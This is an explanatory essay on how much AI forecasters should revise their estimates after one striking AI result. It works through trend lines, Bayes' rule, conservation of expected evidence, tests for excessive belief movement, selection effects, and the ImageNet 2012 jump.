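# How much forecasters should update on one dramatic AI demonstration

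## What a forecaster has to decide when a striking AI result appears

AI forecasters estimate how likely AI systems are to reach given levels of ability by given dates. Most of their evidence comes in small pieces, but occasionally a single result seems to show much more progress than they had forecast, and they have to decide how much to revise their estimates.

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. No program had ever beaten a professional in an even game. When they announced the win three months later, Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) made the same claim. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, doubted the ten-year figure because he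 knew of no careful survey behind it. Michael Bowling, who had built a famous poker program, had told him a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the progress of past Go programs to a date four years away, which Brundage counted as one year off. The win was therefore a decade early by DeepMind's account but close to schedule by Brundage's. A forecaster who believed DeepMind had reason to bring forward many other predicted dates, far more than one who believed Brundage.

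### Forecasts, trend lines and base rates

A forecast is a claim about the future that includes a probability (such as a 30% chance that some program beats the world champion by 2020) or an expected date. An update is the change in that probability or date after new evidence. Here, the evidence is a demonstration, a single public AI result that attracts wide attention, such as a match won or a famous problem solved. The amount of attention doesn't indicate how large the update should be. By Google DeepMind's count, more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo's March 2016 match, but the size of the audience had no effect on the program's strength.

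To judge a demonstration, a forecaster needs earlier results on the same scale. Many of these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as photographs to label, with a fixed scoring rule. Researchers can use them to compare systems from different years. The forecaster can fit a curve to past scores and extend this trend line to the date of the new result to get the expected score. A result far above the line is a discontinuity. Its size is the number of extra years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to reach the same score.

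Drawing the trend line takes judgement, and the choice of curve can decide whether there was a surprise at all. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected historical cases of sudden technological progress, describes its procedure in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Its researchers use a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly have some other shape, and they do not look for a better fit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examines the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships between 1637 and 1876. It counts eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when the trend is a straight line or an exponential curve, but none when it is a hyperbola, which eventually steepens faster than any exponential.

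A trend line belongs to one measure. A base rate is broader: it is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. If jumps of more than ten years are rare across technologies in general, then the claim that one has just occurred starts from a low probability, however exciting the announcement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes them to be rare on measures that people naturally care about. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.)

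### The Elo rating

A game like chess or Go has no fixed exam for players to sit. Their strength shows only against other players. Chess federations deal with this by means of the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and AI researchers have borrowed it for Go. Every player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the score that each should expect against the other. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) works through the formula. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

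expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

With equal ratings, the power of ten is 1 and the expected score is one half. With a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, also gives 0.76 for any lead between 198 and 206 points. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91. Berg expresses this as odds of ten to one in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*.

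The formula gives an expected score, which differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. If 30% of the games between two players are draws, an expected score of 0.76 means that the stronger player wins 61% of games and loses 9%. The difference is considerable in chess, where Berg found that strong players with equal ratings draw between 35% and 55% of the time. In Go, draws are very rare, so the expected score and the chance of winning are nearly equal.

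Since only the gap between ratings matters, adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and a rating has no meaning outside its own pool of players. The scale is useful to a forecaster because it shows progress long before victory. For example, a hypothetical program that starts 200 points below the world champion and gains 50 points every year should at first score about 1.4 points in a six-game match against the champion. Eight years later, when it is 200 points ahead, it should score about 4.6. Only one of those years would produce the headline, although the program improved by the same amount in each.

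### Five readings of a surprising result

The invented program is a case of threshold crossing, in which a result stays on the trend line but passes a level that people care about. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. Anyone who records only whether boats have reached the island will see nothing for centuries and then a sudden success. Reaching it may matter enormously to the people who live there, but it gives a forecaster of boat performance no reason to revise the forecast.

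A result can also look sudden because it continues an untracked trend, meaning steady progress that nobody was measuring or publishing. Early cotton gins may be an example. In AI Impacts' data, machines from 1747 and 1788 each appear as a jump of more than a thousand years of progress, but its researchers think both jumps could easily be due to their own ignorance of earlier machines.

When progress really was sudden, it may have been a level jump, a change of slope, or both. A level jump is a one-off gain, after which progress continues at the old rate. A team might get such a gain by moving its program from one computer to a thousand, which it can do only once. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate itself. The record temperature at which any material superconducts, or carries current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. AI Impacts calculates that the rate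 rose to 5.7 degrees a year around the discovery of one ceramic compound in 1987. That compound also raised the record by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate, so a single discovery can raise both the level and the slope.

The remaining possibility is that the jump is an artefact of how people measured progress or which measure they picked. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, corrects for one such artefact, which is that progress can look faster just because companies release models more often. Even when the measurements are accurate, anyone who searches through enough measures will find one that leapt. AI Impacts leaves out measures of this sort, and gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to one researcher's street, over the period when the researcher's household discovered that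 the store was the cheapest. Journalists can select in much the same way without meaning to, since a new model that does about as well as expected is not much of a story.

### Why the readings lead to different forecasts

Suppose the best program at some game was rated 2,000, 2,050, 2,100 and 2,150 in four successive years. The trend predicts a rating of 2,200 in the fifth year. If the program reaches 2,200 and so overtakes a champion rated 2,190, that is a threshold crossing, but the forecast for the sixth year is still 2,250.

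Suppose instead that a new program in the fifth year has an apparent rating of 2,400. That is 200 points above the trend line, which at 50 points a year would not reach 2,400 for another four years. The other four readings can all explain this rating, but they imply different forecasts for the sixth year.

| Reading of the 2,400 | Yearly gain from now on | Forecast for the sixth year |
|---|---|---|
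| Artefact: the program's real strength is 2,200 | 50 | 2,250 |
| Level jump: a one-off gain, then the old rate | 50 | 2,450 |
| Untracked trend: unpublished versions had been gaining 100 a year | 100 | 2,500 |
| Change of slope: this year's gain of 250 is the new rate | 250 | 2,650 |

The forecasts from the level jump and the change of slope differ by 200 rating points after only one year. This is a large gap, since a program rated 2,650 should take about 76% of the points in games against one rated 2,450. The forecaster has to choose a row, or at least spread probability across the rows, before the sixth year's result is in.

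As a working rule, AI Impacts researchers do not immediately assume after one jump that the faster pace will last, but after two in a row they generally do, and start a new trend. The rule helps forecasters avoid mistaking every good year for a lasting change, but when the slope really has changed, they will underestimate progress for a while.

Recent AI progress shows how large the error can be. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model, have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who treated the first reasoning models as a one-time jump, and kept expecting 6 points a year, would have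 underestimated the best score by another 8 points each year. Epoch AI found a one-time gain as well as a trend two to three times faster, so a forecaster who expected only faster growth would have missed that initial gain.

### Three questions that people run together

When people argue about whether a result was a breakthrough, they are often arguing about several things at once:

- How surprising was the result, given the trend line and the forecasts that people had made beforehand?
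- What should a forecaster now expect from the next results on the same task?
- What should a forecaster now expect for other abilities?

How surprising a result is depends on the past, so the degree of surprise doesn't settle the forecaster's other questions. The invented program's rating of 2,400 is equally far above the trend line in every row of the table, yet the forecasts for the following year differ by as much as 400 points. Later results on the same task depend on why this one happened, and knowing that it came four years early doesn't explain why.

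Forecasting other abilities is harder, because a forecaster also has to know how much of the result came from methods that work elsewhere. Here even an unsurprising result may be informative. Brundage thought people should be somewhat less impressed by the suddenness of AlphaGo's win than they were, but he still took it as a sign that deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks improve by trial and error, keeps getting better with more hardware and data. That trend would matter for any task to which the method applies. Silver and Hassabis hoped to extend their methods one day to climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. Their hope may have been reasonable, but a score of five games to nil cannot confirm it, because the score does not show how much of the win came from the general method and how much from the team's expertise in Go.

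The opposite mistake is to see rapid progress on some tasks and assume it everywhere. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have made a deliberate effort to improve. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a benchmark of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it may have missed a real change. Even so, a forecaster would need a further argument to assume a similar acceleration in, say, legal advice or scientific judgement.

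Forecasters have faced these questions since at least 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion. They faced them again in April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a new language model described a "striking leap in scores". The questions came up once more that November, when *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

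| Date | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2012 | The neural network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world Go titles, 4–1 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents the language model GPT-3 |
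| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic publishes test results for Claude Mythos Preview |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the AI model Claude, announces a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

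## Using Bayes' rule to set the size of the update

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. A forecaster can use it to work out how far a demonstration should move an estimate, but has to supply two things first: how probable each explanation of the result seemed beforehand, and how probable such a result would be if that explanation were true. The rule is simplest when it compares two hypotheses at a time. For hypotheses A and B and evidence E,

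P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of A against B after the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. If A starts at odds of 1 to 7 against B, and the evidence is eight times more probable under A, the odds become 8 to 7, so A is now slightly more likely than B.

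This formula has no separate term for excitement, so a demonstration's staging matters only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than another. Suppose a company unveils its result in a live broadcast, and the probability of its doing so was 0.9 whether or not progress had sped up. The 0.9 multiplies both the top and the bottom of the likelihood ratio and cancels out. But if companies reserve live broadcasts for results they have checked carefully, a broadcast is weak evidence against a measuring error. Rarity alone doesn't change the odds either, so a result with a one-in-a-thousand chance under both hypotheses leaves them the same.

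### A worked example

The invented game program's rating reached 2,400 in a year when the trend line predicted 2,200. A forecaster considers four hypotheses: progress is on trend and the 2,400 is a lucky high point in the usual scatter, there was a level jump, the slope changed, or the figure is an artefact of measurement. She leaves out untracked trends to keep the calculation short. All the numbers in the table are invented.

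| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of so striking a result | After the result | Chance that a rival's next model lands on the old line | After the rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 70% | 0.05 | 23% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Level jump | 15% | 0.40 | 40% | 0.4 | 45% |
| Change of slope | 10% | 0.40 | 27% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Artefact | 5% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.5 | 14% |

She multiplies each prior by the chance of the result under that hypothesis, which gives 0.035, 0.060, 0.040 and 0.015. These products add up to 0.15, the probability she gave beforehand to a result this striking. She then divides each product by 0.15 to get the fourth column.

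The probability that something real has changed, by a level jump or a change of slope, has risen from 25% to 67%, which is a large update. But the result was equally probable under both, so it doesn't help her distinguish between them. A level jump is still one and a half times as probable as a change of slope, as it was before the result. A rating of 2,500 would have helped only if it were more probable under one than under the other.

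The next result helps distinguish these explanations. A rival company releases a program that scores on the old trend line. This is quite probable if progress is on trend or the 2,400 was an artefact. It is also fairly probable after a level jump, since the rival may not have the ingredient that gave the first team its one-off gain. It is improbable after a change of slope, because the whole field would be moving faster. The probability of a change of slope falls to about 8%, which is lower than before the first demonstration.

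The forecast for the first team's next version is 2,250 if the 2,400 was luck or an artefact, 2,450 after a level jump and 2,650 after a change of slope. Weighted by the probabilities after the demonstration, these forecasts average about 2,437. With the probabilities updated for the rival's model, the average falls to about 2,371. None of the hypotheses predicts that rating, so the forecaster would do better to publish the whole spread than the average alone.

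The invented number most worth arguing about is probably the 0.05, the chance that an unchanged trend would produce so striking a result. If the measure is noisy and the true figure is 0.15, on trend is still the most likely hypothesis at 48%, and change of slope reaches only 18%. Forecasters had this dispute in February 2026 over METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In a comment on *AI 157 burn the boats*, a weekly round-up of AI news, one reader objected that people were updating too much on a measurement that METR's own staff had called noisy. The objection is sound, because noise makes a high reading more probable under every hypothesis, including an unchanged trend. But we need to know how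 noisy the measurement is to work out how much smaller the update should be.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster can also use Bayes' rule before a demonstration, to check that her plans for updating make sense. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not arrive, then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by its chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this law its popular name. Statisticians know it as a case of the law of total expectation.

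Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a certain demonstration this year, and that seeing it would raise her estimate to 45%. If the demonstration doesn't happen, she has to lower her estimate to about 9.3%, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one: 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 9.3% ≈ 20%. Many people would plan to move to 45% after a success and stay at 20% otherwise. Those estimates average 27.5%, so either the 20% is too low or the planned increase is too big.

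Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Spee could see that the court counted either one as proof because he had watched many trials, whereas someone who followed a single trial would have heard only half of the reasoning.

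When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some observers, a reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked its author whether he was over-updating on one model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have aimed for a cheap model instead of the most impressive one it could build. (The author replied that most of his update came from elsewhere.) The suggestion may well be right, but a forecaster who gives dull releases less weight for this reason has to give impressive ones less weight too. If an impressive release has a probability of 0.8 when progress is fast and 0.4 when it is slow, seeing one doubles the odds of fast progress, and seeing a dull release divides them by three. If companies often hold back, so that an impressive release has a probability of only 0.6 even when progress is fast, a dull release cuts the odds by only a third, but an impressive one multiplies them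 by only 1.5.

### Updating before the demonstration

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies this law to people who become more alarmed every time a new model comes out. He argues that if they can foresee the alarm, they should feel it now. He was writing about the probability of "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the argument applies to any forecast that demonstrations tend to move.

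His example was GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone is 80% confident that it will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of doom at 50% if they saw that it was, and at 10% otherwise. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But a scary smart model feels abstract before they see it, and they may guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%, which would make today's estimate 18%.

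In principle, a bettor could exploit the mistake. The bettor asks them to agree now to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The sale goes through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so they accept. When the model arrives they find that they value the ticket at $50, and they have to sell it for $30. (Collecting on the ticket would be a problem, as Carlsmith acknowledges.)

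Carlsmith points out that a forecaster should never give more than a 1/x chance to her probability rising x-fold. Someone who puts doom at 1%, and would go to 10% on seeing some demonstration, must therefore give that demonstration at most a 10% chance of appearing. If she gave it a 20% chance, those cases alone would contribute 2 percentage points to the average of her possible future estimates, which has to equal her current 1%.

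He applies the test to himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that the advanced AI systems that could cause it would arrive by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems arrive. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he encountered one, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

Bayes' rule requires a forecaster's average expected change in confidence to be zero, but, as Carlsmith explains, she can often predict the direction of the change. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99. People often overstate the rule. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, an April 2026 post that charts changes in forecasters' dates for AGI,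 includes the remark that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update.

Forecasters can even predict that they will probably raise their estimate of an outcome they think unlikely. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of passengers on a riverboat who are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. They know that if there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is now 8%, and there is an 80% chance that in a mile it will be 10%. A sceptic about AI risk who thinks AGI likely may be in a similar position and can reasonably expect to grow more worried for a while. But if the passengers see no sign, their estimate should rise by only two percentage points. If it jumps to 50%, they didn't believe their original estimates.

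The argument's mathematics is secure, but applying it to demonstrations assumes that the forecaster's later reaction will be sound. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem much more probable on the plane, but who shouldn't raise the estimate today. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have more data, which seems fair. However, a future forecaster will also have read the headlines, which may sway her more than they should. She can guard against this by writing down, before the event, what she would conclude from each possible outcome. If she later wants to update much further, she should be able to identify something in the evidence that she had not allowed for. If she can't, the extra update is probably due to nerves.

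The old estimate may also have been bad. Carlsmith says that forecasters in this position should admit the error and move to the better number, even if the move is larger than their earlier beliefs allowed. That seems right, because a forecaster who had never thought of a hypothesis had no real probability for it, and staying consistent with a careless guess has little value. But the limits on updating then no longer bind anyone willing to admit an error, so they are better for exposing a poor estimate than for replacing it.

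The argument is strongest for threshold crossings. A forecaster who had the trend line knew roughly when a program would pass the champion, and should have made nearly all of the update years before the match. The argument is weaker when the result was a surprise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had thought that to automate coding, a model would need to complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled person three years. The group's *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that he cut this to one year because of how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. Whether he moved too late depends on how likely he had thought it was that such a good model would appear by early 2026. The group also reports that agentic coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, so at least part of the evidence was new.

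### A test for forecasters who swing too much

Most outsiders can't judge whether a forecaster chose the right likelihood ratios, but they can see how her published probability changes. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to test this record without knowing what evidence she received. It defines the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

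The proof takes two lines. If the probability goes from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When the forecaster's probability is p, the factor (2p − 1) is already fixed, and the average of q equals p by conservation of expected evidence. The whole expression therefore averages to zero.

When a question resolves, all the initial uncertainty disappears, so the expected movement over the life of the question is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

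Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 45% after an impressive release, returns to 20% after a dull one, and then repeats both moves. Each 25-point swing adds 0.0625 (0.25 squared), so her four swings add up to 0.25. The average for the whole life of a question that starts at 20% is only 0.16, and she has exceeded it while ending back at 20%, no closer to an answer.

Her total movement alone is not enough to show that she isn't updating as a Bayesian would. Augenblick and Rabin derive a cutoff for total movement that a Bayesian exceeds at most 5% of the time, whatever kind of evidence arrives. The cutoff is 2.69 for a forecaster who starts at 50%, and their formula gives about 2.18 for one who starts at 20%, so she would need about 35 such swings to exceed it. They regard the cutoffs as very conservative and think the true value for a start of 50% is closer to 1.31.

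Repeated swings between the same two values are stronger evidence that a forecaster is not updating as a Bayesian would. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated a limit on how likely such swings are. A Bayesian at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and at 30% has at most a 7/8 chance of ever returning to 20%. Ten round trips therefore have a probability of at most half a percent. By the same reasoning, the forecaster's two round trips between 20% and 45% have a probability of at most about 9%. That is suspicious but not proof, and it is weaker evidence if a critic noticed the pattern only after searching through many forecasters' records.

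A forecaster may use up her movement in many small steps or a few big ones. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that a belief starting at 50% and moving one point at a time takes 2,500 steps, on average, to reach certainty. With ten-point steps, it takes 25. One ten-point jump after a demonstration therefore uses as much movement as a hundred one-point changes. Lawrence, a critic, objected that evidence may arrive less evenly. If it all comes on the day of the event, most weeks may bring no update above one point. Both agreed that many small updates are reasonable under some assumptions and not under others, so counting a forecaster's updates is a poor way to judge her.

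Augenblick and Rabin's test works better on many forecasts together. When they applied it to 3,408 forecasters of geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. But a forecaster can pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who starts from a foolish prior and updates correctly will usually pass, and so will someone who never hears half of the evidence. Overreactions and underreactions can also cancel out, so a forecaster who makes both errors may pass. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

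Another check is whether the forecaster's earlier probabilities predict her later changes. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this check to language models' reasoning by fitting a straight line to the change in belief against the prior belief. The slope should be zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which uses both tests on AI agents, interprets a positive slope as entrenchment, in which high beliefs tend to rise further, and a negative slope as overreaction.

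Neither the total-movement cutoff nor the round-trip bound works on expected dates, the form in which many people state their AI forecasts. A 50-point move in a probability is always big because probabilities only range from 0% to 100%, but a five-year move in an expected date may be big or small. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, there is some Bayesian who would be likely to produce it. Testing date forecasts therefore also requires the forecaster's variance, which is the average squared distance between the true date and her expected date. Her expected movement equals the expected fall in this variance. If her standard deviation is eight years, her variance is 64, and each five-year shift counts as 25 (five squared) of movement. She can therefore expect movement equal to only about two and a half such shifts before the answer is known.

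According to the post on AGI dates, most of the forecasters it covers moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025, and everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. These reversals look like overreaction, but confirming that would require knowing how uncertain each forecaster was at the time of each forecast. Checking would be much easier if forecasters stated their probability that AGI will arrive by 2030 every few months.

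### Headlines and the results nobody reports

Companies and journalists publicize the most striking of many results, and this selection changes the likelihood ratio. So far the forecaster has not accounted for this, and has treated the demonstration as a single result she happened to see.

Suppose 40 benchmark results come out in a season and, if nothing has changed, each has an independent 2% chance of looking like a jump through luck alone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%, so a headline about a big leap is more likely than not even when nothing has changed.

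To calculate how much such a headline should change a forecast, suppose that each result would have a 10% chance of looking like a jump if progress were really accelerating. Suppose also that the results are independent and that the forecaster starts with a 12.5% probability of acceleration, or odds of 1 to 7.

| What the forecaster knows | Likelihood ratio for acceleration | Probability of acceleration afterwards |
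|---|---|---|
| The one benchmark she named in advance jumped | 5 | 42% |
| At least one of the 40 jumped | 1.8 | 20% |
| Exactly one of the 40 jumped, and 39 did not | 0.18 | 2.5% |

In the last row, the forecaster has also looked up the 39 results that nobody wrote about, and the evidence is now against acceleration by more than five to one. If progress had accelerated, she should have seen about four jumps, but she saw only one. This calculation treats the results as independent, which they aren't. One model often takes many of the tests, and its scores rise and fall together, so 40 benchmarks may amount to far fewer separate trials. Looking up the other results then changes the odds by less, but a forecaster who reads only the headlines still can't tell which row applies to her.

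A milestone that she named is in the top row because she chose which result to look at before she knew the outcome. She can name more than one. If she names five benchmarks and at least one jumps, the likelihood ratio is still about 4.3.

This protection is only partial, because thousands of people make predictions about AI and the ones that come true get quoted afterwards. A stranger's successful prediction has therefore also been selected. Companies also work towards well-known milestones, so a jump on a famous test may reflect where a company spent its effort. In that case, the jump would be less surprising under the hypothesis that overall progress had not changed.

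### Quiet months

The forecaster who would fall from 20% to 9% if no demonstration came within the year can lower her estimate month by month. Suppose the demonstration is equally likely in each month that it has not yet happened. She should then drop from 20% to about 19.3% after one month without a demonstration, to about 15% after six, and to 9% after twelve. Each monthly drop is easy to overlook, but together they balance the jump to 45% that she would have made if the demonstration had come.

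A forecast can drift in this way and still be rational. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* discusses a wartime forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that fell almost every day, which had puzzled the blogger Scott Alexander. A share price that did the same for twenty days would suggest that investors were making a predictable mistake. But when a question asks whether something sudden will happen before a deadline, its probability should usually fall a little each day and occasionally jump. Augenblick and Rabin describe the opposite case, in which a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe. His chances rise slightly each day without a gaffe and drop to zero if he commits one.

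If a forecaster updates on demonstrations but ignores the periods without them, her forecasts will be too high on average, even if she weighs each demonstration perfectly. But a period without demonstrations is evidence only to the extent that she would have heard about any advances. If companies keep their best systems unpublished for a year, a month without public demonstrations is weak evidence about what they have built.

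The weight of a quiet period also depends on how much work was done during it. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains Tom Davidson's method for estimating the chance of AGI from the fact that nobody has built it yet, which treats the past as a series of failed trials. A trial may be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far, or a 1% increase in the total years researchers have put in. If a trial is a calendar year, each year without AGI counts as one failure. If it is a 1% increase in computation, a year in which that computation quadruples counts as about 139 failures, and a year in which it doesn't grow counts as none.

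## ImageNet 2012 and measuring a jump in years of progress

To apply Bayes' rule to a benchmark score, a forecaster must estimate how probable the score would have been if nothing had changed. She can start by measuring how far the score lies from the trend line. The 2012 ImageNet contest shows how to express that distance in years of progress, and how unreliable the result is when the trend is short.

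ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Its creators gathered the pictures from the web and paid online workers to label them. From 2010, teams in an annual contest received about 1.2 million of the labelled photographs, in 1,000 categories such as leopard, mite and cherry, and built programs to label new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which none of the guesses was correct.

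The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The 2012 runner-up had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. It was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the whole picture in successive layers and learns from labelled examples what each filter should detect. The five other teams in the classification contest relied mainly on hand-designed features, such as summaries of the directions of edges in each patch of a picture.

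Accounts of the contest give AlexNet's error rate as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both are correct because the team submitted more than one version. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, and adding two networks first trained on the whole ImageNet collection reduced it to 15.3%. The official ImageNet results describe the 16.4% entry as "using only supplied training data". It is the better figure for measuring a jump, since the 15.3% partly reflects extra photographs.

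### Three sizes for the same jump

The size of a discontinuity is

years of discontinuity = (progress since the last result ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last result

AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year and goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up a century's progress at once does not count as discontinuous.

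Accuracy on ImageNet rose 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet raised it another 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so the jump was 2.9 years.

This calculation treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain, which is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It also tries two other scales. On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional cuts count equally, so going from 20% to 10% counts the same as going from 2% to 1%. The other scale is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of photographs a program labels per mistake.

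| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | −1.83 | −1.95 | −2.61 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years |

Rounded, these are the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports. The 15.3% entry would give 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years.

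The contest's test photographs changed between years, so some of the difference could come from easier or harder photographs. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also tested one of their networks on the 2010 photographs, where it had an error rate of 17.0%. The best published result on those photographs since the 2010 contest had been 25.7%. With these figures, the jumps are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years, slightly smaller but in the same range.

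None of these figures reaches ten years, the minimum AI Impacts counts as a substantial discontinuity. On the raw error rate, though, no program could have reached it. A perfect program in 2012 would have gained 25.8 points, which at 2.4 points a year is a jump of only 9.75 years. On the other two scales, a perfect score would be an infinite jump. A forecaster who hears that a result was "not a discontinuity" should therefore check how large a jump was possible on the scale used. She should also ask whether ten years is the right threshold for her purpose, since a jump of even three years mattered a great deal for predicting the 2013 contest.

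### Why two earlier results are not enough

A straight line, an exponential curve and a reciprocal curve can all fit the 2010 and 2011 results exactly, so those results can't establish which shape is right. The choice makes little difference to a forecast for 2012. The three curves predict error rates of 23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%, all at least seven points above AlexNet's 16.4%. But they reach 16.4% in about 2015, 2016 and 2018 respectively. Measuring the jump in years therefore means extrapolating several years past the data, rather than the one year needed to measure it in percentage points.

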